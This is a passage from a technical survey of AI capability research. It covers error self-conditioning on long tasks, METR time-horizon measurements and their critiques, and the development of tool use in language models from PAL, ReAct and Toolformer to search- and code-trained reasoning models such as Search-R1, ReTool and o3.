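In the formula, the first mistake ends the run, so self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon. It matters on tasks where the model can repair a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely before the model has repaired the first.

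Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models toward correct results instead of probable continuations. Or the models may work on each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the chains of thought that the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

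Two other results favor the explanation based on deleted text. Gemma 3 models that wrote a chain of thought still self-conditioned when their earlier reasoning was left in the record. Without any reasoning, Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when the software showed it only the most recent turns. Neither result rules out an effect of training. If Qwen3 was simply ignoring its old answers, it was avoiding its mistakes without finding them, and planted-error tests measure the ability to find them.

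Prompting the models to check the previous total on every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, worked less well. It helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### How many steps fit in one answer

In another version of the task, the model received a list of words all at once and gave only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

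| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | at most 6 words |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If accuracy were the same at every step, Claude's result would correspond to 99.95% per step and GPT-5's to 99.99%, a difference that few short tests could detect. The lengths are approximate because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials for each of the strongest models.

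R1 and V3 started from the same base model, so size can't explain the gap between them. But their training differed, and R1 used many more tokens. Chain-of-thought prompting alone lengthened the lists considerably, and reasoning models lengthened them further.

In principle, a transformer could learn to add up a long list without writing out any steps, because the additions can happen in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2×2 matrix multiplications. Researchers generally believe that a network of fixed depth can't compute these for arbitrarily long chains. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the models handled much longer chains with it.

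An agent doing real work chooses among many possible actions, some much harder than others, and several plans may work. It can often undo a mistake, whereas this task counts a run as failed at the first one. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled what happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent may also do this because it can't find a better action.

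### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Three months before that experiment, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had interpreted failures on long problems as a limit of reasoning models. They varied the size of four kinds of puzzle and compared models that reason at length with similar ones that don't, such as R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at larger sizes.

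One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right and never recovers from a mistake would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its success would appear to collapse even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

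*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, criticizes the test. Some answers were too long for the models' output limits. The solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi has 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens per move it would be five times as long as the longest response DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero in training. A ten-disk solution would fit easily, so this objection applies only to the largest puzzles. The reply also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, and the scoring counted not solving them as a failure of reasoning. It adds that a solution's length is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but follows a simple rule, while a river-crossing puzzle may need few moves but a lot of searching.

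Sinha and colleagues accept that the models failed but dispute the reason. They argue that the models knew the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong, but failed to carry it out. This explanation works well for the Tower of Hanoi but is less convincing for puzzles with short solutions, where there are few moves to get wrong. It also doesn't help someone who needs a thousand correct moves in a row, unless the model can write a program to produce them.

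The puzzles show that reasoning models can complete tasks only up to some length, but not that this limit is fixed. By the end of 2025, models could complete much longer tasks.

### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time $t$. The curve has the form

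$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in the original measurements. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If the chance of failure per step were constant, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates, so much of the variation must come from differences between tasks other than length. METR also counts only tasks that people couldn't easily split up, so adding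 up 2,176 numbers would not count as a long task.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. METR (2026) then enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

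| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which changed its revised figures from January. By May, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

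METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

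### Objections to the time horizons

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people may not be equal increases in its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from using human time to measure difficulty.

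The human times are uncertain as well. At the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon, unless METR's human testers were systematically more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

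A more serious concern is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The human completion times are those of a capable newcomer, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that require judgment, and the models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

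*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated to METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from a general index of model ability, not from METR's tests, so the gap is stronger evidence against forecasts based on the chart than against METR's measurements. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of any kind of work.

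### How much of the rise comes from reasoning

Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better tool use. Reasoning training could contribute to all of these, but newer models also differ in size, other training and the amount of computation they use.

The trend began years before o1, so reasoning models can't have started it, but they may have sped it up. Greenblatt gives the historical doubling time as 210 days, which would make horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year. At the 2025 doubling time of 135 days, they would grow 6.5-fold, about twice as much. If the old trend would have continued anyway, reasoning models can account for at most that extra factor of two in 2025. But progress from older methods might have slowed without them, in which case reasoning models would account for more of the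 growth.

The evaluation software seems to have mattered little. METR ran o3 on the new tasks in two systems and got horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. Both systems gave the model tools, so this comparison can't show how much the tools contributed.

The Qwen3 experiment isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the same models ran with thinking on and off, but it covers only the running-sum task. A comparable test for software would run one model on METR's tasks in both modes, with the same tools.

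## Tool use before reasoning models

A model that gets one in every few hundred additions wrong can avoid these errors by using a program to add. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried three main ways of connecting models to calculators, search engines and Python: having the model write a program, prompting it to alternate between reasoning and actions, and training it on examples of useful tool calls. These models had not been trained to reason at length, so most of the gains came from the software and the tools.

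### One tool call, step by step

In a simple example from *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model is completing a sentence that begins "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or".

1. The model writes an opening bracket, which marks the start of a call, then the name of a tool and its input: Calculator(400 / 1400).
2. It writes an arrow. The software watches for this symbol and stops generating text.
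3. The software runs the calculator and adds the result, 0.29, and a closing bracket to the text.
4. The model resumes with the result in front of it and writes "29%) passed the test".

The model only ever writes text, and each part of that text can go wrong.

- The model may not make a call at all. With ordinary decoding, Toolformer used a tool on 8.5% of one set of factual questions. When the software started a call whenever the opening bracket was among the ten likeliest tokens, the model used one on every question, and accuracy rose from 19.3% to 26.3%.
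- It may choose the wrong tool. A Wikipedia search for "400 / 1400" would return nothing useful.
- It may send the wrong input. In a text about 85 patients, who made up 23% of a group, one call divided 85 by 23 and got a meaningless 3.70.
- It may misread the result. A search prompted by the phrase "fast train to success" returned a passage about a song from 1971, which the model had to ignore.
- It may not know when to stop. Schick and colleagues allowed one call per input to prevent endless loops, but this also meant that the model couldn't follow a bad search with a better one.

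### Writing a program

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex write its reasoning steps as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. In one example from their prompt, the task is to work out how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as "bagel_cost", multiplies the number of bagels by the price, and subtracts the result from $23.

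On GSM8K, Codex scored 72.0% by writing programs and 65.6% with a chain of thought. The gap widened when the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex then scored 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with a chain of thought. In 16 of the 25 cases they read, the model's written steps were nearly the same for large numbers as for small ones, so most of the new errors were in the arithmetic.

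Codex scored only 23.2% on GSM8K when it had to work out the result of its program without the interpreter. The advantage of programs over chains of thought therefore came from running the code rather than from the programming style of the prompt. This advantage shrank when more computation was spent on each problem. With a majority vote over 40 samples, programs scored 80.4% and chains of thought 78.0%, probably because arithmetic errors differ from sample to sample and are outvoted.

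If the model misreads the problem, its program computes the wrong quantity, and the interpreter can't detect the mistake. Shortly after PAL, another group published Program of Thoughts, which used the same idea, and tested it only on mathematics. Gao and colleagues had also tested PAL on tasks such as counting the vegetables in a list. Both methods usually ran one program at the end, so the model never received the result and couldn't respond to it.

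### Alternating reasoning and actions

In a search, the first result often determines what to look for next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore prompted PaLM to write a thought, then an action, then read what the action returned, and repeat this until it was ready to answer. For factual questions, the available actions were to fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

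This was tested on HotpotQA and FEVER, in which the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to judge it.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no tools | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without written thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought, no tools | 33.4% | 60.4% |
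| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback if it finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback if the samples disagree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct alone did slightly worse than a chain of thought on HotpotQA, even though it could look things up. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. Combinations of the two methods did best because the methods tended to fail in different ways.

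The gains were larger on tasks where the model had to act. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, ReAct completed 71% with the best of six prompts, and a version that acted without writing out thoughts completed 45%. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time and the version without thoughts 30.1%, while human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. It attributes the performance to the close similarity between the example tasks in the prompt and the test tasks, and finds that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could hurt performance. Similarity alone doesn't explain the gap Yao and colleagues measured, because they used the same example tasks with and without thoughts. The 2024 findings still give good reason to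 doubt that a few examples would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Fine-tuning made ReAct less dependent on the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter PaLM model performed worse with ReAct prompting than with any of the three simpler prompts. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it outperformed a PaLM model nearly eight times its size with any of the prompting methods.

### Training on calls that improve prediction

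ReAct's training examples came from questions with known answers, while Schick and colleagues made theirs from ordinary web text. They showed GPT-J, the model used in STaR, a few examples of each tool and had it insert possible calls into a large collection of documents. They then ran every call and kept only those whose results made the next words of the document easier to predict.

Let $L$ be the model's loss on the words $x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots$ that follow the call, given some extra text $z$ at the start:

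$$L(z) = -\sum_{j \geq i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives the real words a high probability. The weights $w$ fall to zero after five tokens, so the result has to help almost immediately. The filter keeps a call if

$$\min\big(L(\text{nothing}),\ L(\text{call without its result})\big) - L(\text{call with its result}) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The middle term is there because a call can give away the answer by its wording alone, and such a call teaches the model nothing about using results.

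Suppose that the first token after the call is "29", and that the calculator's result raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.8. Its weight is one third, so the loss falls by $\frac{1}{3}\ln 16 \approx 0.92$ if the other tokens are unaffected. A threshold of 0.5 would keep this call, but a threshold of 1 would discard it. The call that divided 85 patients by 23 scored −0.02 because its result made the next words slightly harder to predict, so the filter removed it. The search that found the song scored 0.92, so a threshold of 0.5 failed to remove it.

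The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the documents containing the surviving calls. To separate the effect of the training from that of the tools, they also tested the trained model with calls blocked. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, GPT-J scored 7.5%, while the trained model scored 14.8% with calls blocked and 40.4% with them allowed. About seven points of the gain came from the training and 26 from the calculator. GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large as GPT-J, scored 14.0%.

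Search helped much less. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, allowing search calls raised the model's score from 46.7% to 48.8%, while GPT-3 scored 65.9% without search. The search engine often returned poor matches, and the model couldn't rephrase its query. The model also couldn't pass one tool's output to another, because the method had generated every training call separately. Useful calls were also rare in web text, so processing more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand good examples for the calculator.

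### Tools as an outside check

Huang and colleagues showed that models in 2023 were poor at judging their own answers. A tool can supply information that the model doesn't have, and how much this helps depends on the information.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, run it on tests, explain the code line by line and then fix it. The two tasks were translating C++ functions into Python (TransCoder) and writing short Python functions from a description (MBPP). The table shows the best result among several kinds of feedback, with and without running the code.

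| Model and task | First program | Revised without running it | Revised after running tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8% | 76.4% | 80.6% |

The TransCoder setup favored revision because the model saw all ten tests for each problem, the same tests decided its score, and the scaffold revised only programs that had failed one. Revision therefore could not spoil a correct program, just as in Huang and colleagues' experiments with the answer key. Tests are more often available in practice than an answer key, though, since programmers translating old code often have them. MBPP is a stricter benchmark because the model saw only one of the three tests for each problem. Running that test roughly doubled the gain from revision.

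In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) used Google search to check factual answers and a Python interpreter to check programs that solved mathematics problems. They then repeated the experiment without the tools, so the model had to criticize its answer from memory. These are the results for ChatGPT.

| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
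| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Most of the gain on the factual questions disappeared without search, but most of the gain on mathematics remained without the interpreter. ChatGPT kept 4.5 of its 5.7-point gain on GSM8K, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that feedback from tools is crucial. Results for an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, do fit the claim, because revision raised its GSM8K score by 2.1 points with the interpreter and lowered it by 1.8 without. The interpreter is probably a weaker check here than in Self-Debug because there were no tests, so it could show that a program had crashed or had returned 62, but not that 62 was wrong.

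Gou and colleagues also let the model search before its first answer, the comparison that Kamoi and colleagues recommend. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT scored 39.1% with ReAct, almost as much as with CRITIC, and applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers lowered the score to 37.9%. So the model gained from having a search engine on that test, but it hardly mattered whether it searched before or after answering. On AmbigNQ, applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers raised the score from 52.0% to 60.4%, so checking helped there.

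### SWE-bench and τ-bench

By late 2023, question sets like these were a poor measure of whether a model could do a job. That October, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, the full version of the SWE-bench Lite set that Brown and colleagues used. It has 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, and the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass. In the first results, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues. It had to write each change in one pass, without running any code.

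*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. The agent has tools for reading and changing a company's database, and a written policy it must follow. GPT-4 plays the customer, using instructions the agent can't see. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know.

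Most of the models used function calling, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all offered by then. A developer gives the model a list of functions and their arguments, and at each turn the model either replies to the user or writes a tool call. For the strongest models, function calling worked better than ReAct, in which the model writes out its thoughts and actions. GPT-4o did best, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks.

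A company also needs the agent to succeed every time the same request comes in. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. With $n$ attempts at each task, of which $c$ succeed, the estimate is the average over tasks of

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass^1 is 80%, but its pass^4 is $70/210$, or 33%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any four must therefore include a success. Both measures use the same data, but pass^k falls as $k$ grows while pass@k rises.

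GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance that it solved a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been $0.612^8$, or about 2%. So the agent was reliable on some tasks and failed often or nearly always on others.

The researchers read 40 failed attempts at the shop tasks. Four failed because of mistakes in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36, 55% came from a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information. For example, one customer wanted to swap a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picked the wrong lamp. In another 25%, the agent made the wrong decision, often by breaking a rule. In one case, the policy allowed one exchange per order and required the agent to collect all the items first, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and then couldn't exchange the second.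 In the remaining failures, the agent completed only part of the request.

Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks by only 4.4 points, so the model had mostly been relying on common sense there. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

The scores can be too high or too low. An agent can pass without asking the customer to confirm a return, even though the policy requires this confirmation. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that the original benchmark, even after revisions, contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right outcome.

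### The same methods on a newer model

A customer-service agent can't use Reflexion's restarts, because it has only one chance with each customer. An agent that can try again has to repeat every search. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, measured how these extra attempts affected accuracy and token use in Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking turned off. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the number of tokens relative to a single ReAct run.

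| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 38.3% (1×) | 62.2% (1×) | 75.7% (1×) |
| One run, then revision without new tool calls | 39.2% (1.35×) | 63.7% (1.71×) | 85.9% (1.28×) |
| Majority vote over three runs | 44.4% (3.04×) | 63.3% (3.07×) | 79.2% (3.07×) |
| Three runs, combined by the model | 42.8% (3.86×) | 66.7% (4.29×) | 87.7% (3.75×) |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0% (5.08×) | 78.4% (5.34×) | 84.7% (1.53×) |

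Reflexion's scores are too high and its token use too low because the scaffold checked each answer against the answer key and stopped at the first correct one. This matters most on FEVER, which has only three possible labels. On HotpotQA, Reflexion beat a plain vote by 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs, and used two-thirds more tokens.

Simhadri also worked out from the logs how many questions each method could have answered within a given token budget. On the two search tasks, a single ReAct run per question was the best choice when the budget was little more than the tokens that run needed. Separate runs often found the same evidence and made the same mistake. On each of these tasks, the ten Reflexion attempts that used the most tokens all ended in a wrong answer.

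On GSM8K, revision raised the score by ten points and used 28% more tokens. Part of the gain may have come from correcting errors that the ReAct format had caused. 75.7% is a low score for a 2025 model on grade-school problems, each reply was limited to 512 tokens, and revision without the answer key even beat Reflexion with it. A model allowed to reason at length before its first answer would have left fewer errors to correct.

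## Tool use trained together with reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 could reason at length but could not call a tool while it reasoned. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the model's limitations and predicts that the next version will fix it, because an environment for training tool use is not hard to build. The tool-using models of 2022 to 2024 had not been trained to reason at length. During 2025, developers combined the two abilities, first by prompting reasoning models to search and then by giving models tools during reinforcement learning.

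### Search by prompting

A reasoning model that lacks a fact often guesses and carries on. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-o1* that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average when working on GPQA Diamond. Their scaffold, also called Search-o1, lets the model look things up in the middle of its chain of thought without further training. Following its prompt, the model writes a search query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model and sends the query to a web search engine. In one example, the model has to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction, and it looks up the structure of the starting compound instead of assuming it.

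Web pages are long and mostly irrelevant to the question, so a separate run of the same model reads them and writes a short extract, and only the extract enters the chain of thought. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond for QwQ and for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without reasoning training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.5% | 58.1% |
| One search before reasoning | 47.5% | 58.6% |
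| Searches during reasoning | 47.0% | 61.6% |
| Searches during reasoning, with extracts | not tested | 63.6% |

QwQ's full gain of 5.5 points amounts to 11 of the 198 questions. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary models can't use search effectively on complex problems, but on factual questions Qwen2.5, the ordinary model, used it just as well as QwQ. Searching during reasoning raised HotpotQA scores from 25.4% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 43.0% for QwQ. On programming problems, it lowered QwQ's score from 33.0% to 26.8%, and the extracts only brought the score back to 33.0%.

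### Reinforcement learning with a search engine

Prompting a model to search doesn't make it good at choosing queries. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore used R1-Zero's method to train a model that could search during training. Each attempt at a question goes as follows.

1. The model receives the question and an instruction to reason first, search as often as it wants, and put its final answer between markers.
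2. It writes some reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, a query.
3. The software pauses the model, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and adds them to the text.
4. The model resumes with the passages in its context. It can search again until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
5. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The searches earn no reward of their own.
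6. The training procedure adjusts the parameters, counting only the tokens that the model wrote.

Let $I(y_t)$ be 1 if the model wrote token $y_t$ and 0 if the token came from the search engine. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the training maximizes the average over responses of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

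Here $\rho_t$ and $A_t$ are the probability ratio and the advantage, as in GRPO, but for a single token. If a response has 800 tokens and 600 of them came from Wikipedia, only the other 200 count toward the loss. This rule is called loss masking. Without it, a correct answer would also train the model to write the Wikipedia passages itself. Masking raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.3% to 43.1%.

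Jin and colleagues trained on questions from two datasets and tested on seven. The table gives average accuracy for two instruction-tuned models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| One search before answering | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Search-o1 prompting | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.1% | 22.4% |
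| Reinforcement learning with search | 38.5% | 32.5% |

The larger model did worse when prompted to search while reasoning than when given the results of a single search. Training raised its score with searches during reasoning from 20.6% to 38.5%. The same kind of training without a search engine reached only 27.1%, so the model needed both training and search. The paper's headline improvement of 41% is relative to the single-search score and applies to the best 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained from the base model and scored 43.1%.

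*ReSearch* (2025) also gave the model no worked reasoning to imitate, but trained it with GRPO. Jin and colleagues mostly used the older algorithm PPO because the reward collapsed after many steps of GRPO training. *RE-Searcher* (2025) added planning and self-reflection to make search agents less fragile.

### Reinforcement learning with a code interpreter

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the same with Python. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced manual calculations with code and its output, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Whenever it finished a piece of code, a sandbox ran the code and returned either the output or the error message. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for working code. The training also masked the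 interpreter's output from the loss.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The version without code was also fine-tuned first, on written solutions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But its score may be low for this kind of training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a Qwen model of the same size reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME without tools. Against that score, the advantage of using code would be 20 points instead of 27.

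During reinforcement learning, the model's average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because a few lines of code replaced long calculations. By the end, nearly 98% of its responses contained code. The model also learned to repair its code after an error message, which Feng and colleagues compare to R1-Zero's "aha moment". This is easier than noticing a mistake unaided, because an error message is external feedback.

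The benefit may be much smaller for a model that already reasons well. Feng and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, which then scored 72.5% on the 2024 AIME. They don't report its score before training, but DeepSeek had measured 72.6% for that model without tools. The two groups may have tested under different settings, but these figures show no gain in accuracy from code on that exam.

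Models can also learn from examples, without reinforcement learning, when to use code. In *Agentic-R1*, Du, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used two teachers, R1 and an agent that ran code. When one teacher failed a problem and the other then solved it, the researchers joined the two attempts with a sentence such as "Wait, using text reasoning is too tedious, let us try code reasoning." They took a 7-billion-parameter model already distilled from R1 and trained it on about 2,600 examples, then on corrected versions of its own attempts. Its accuracy rose from 44.5% to 52.0% on combinatorics problems with very large answers, where the difficulty lay in the calculation, but stayed at 40.7% on the 2025 AIME.

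### o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, which can call tools in the middle of their chains of thought. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) states that reinforcement learning taught the models when to use tools as well as how. The tools include web search, Python and image editing, so a model can rotate a photograph of a whiteboard or enlarge part of it while working out what is written there. If a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can look up public data, write a forecast in Python and draw a graph. The announcement doesn't describe the training tasks or the reward.

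Python raised o4-mini's score on the 2025 AIME from 92.7% to 99.5% and o3's from 88.9% to 98.4%, gains of 6.8 and 9.5 points. OpenAI warns against comparing scores with Python to those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam easier. A short program can sometimes find an answer by trying every case, so a model with Python can outscore one without it even if it doesn't reason better.

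Web access causes a similar problem, since a model may find the exact answer to a test question online. When OpenAI tested the models with browsing, it blocked some websites and used another reasoning model to look for signs of copying. It counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

### Keeping the reasoning between tool calls

An agent that makes many calls has to remember why it made them. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes a standard search loop in which the software keeps everything. If $ctx_k$ is the text in front of the model at step $k$, then after a search

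$$ctx_{k+1} = ctx_k + y_k + info_k$$

where $y_k$ is the model's reasoning and query, and $info_k$ is the search result. When the text gets too long, the model can replace it with a summary.

Some software deletes the model's reasoning and keeps only the tool calls and their results. The model then has a record of what it searched for but not why, so it has to work out its plan again. OpenAI lets developers preserve the reasoning around function calls. Its prompting guide for GPT-5 reports that this software change, with the same model, raised the score on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test, from 73.9% to 78.2%.

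Anthropic introduced a related option, interleaved thinking, with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. It let Claude think after each tool result and change its plan, whereas Claude otherwise did its extended thinking only before the first tool call. The developer's software had to send the earlier thinking back along with the tool's output.

But keeping the reasoning fills the context window, and the model has to process that reasoning again at every later step. It may also preserve mistakes that lead to more mistakes, as it did for the Gemma models in the running-sum experiment.

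### Scores on software repair and customer service

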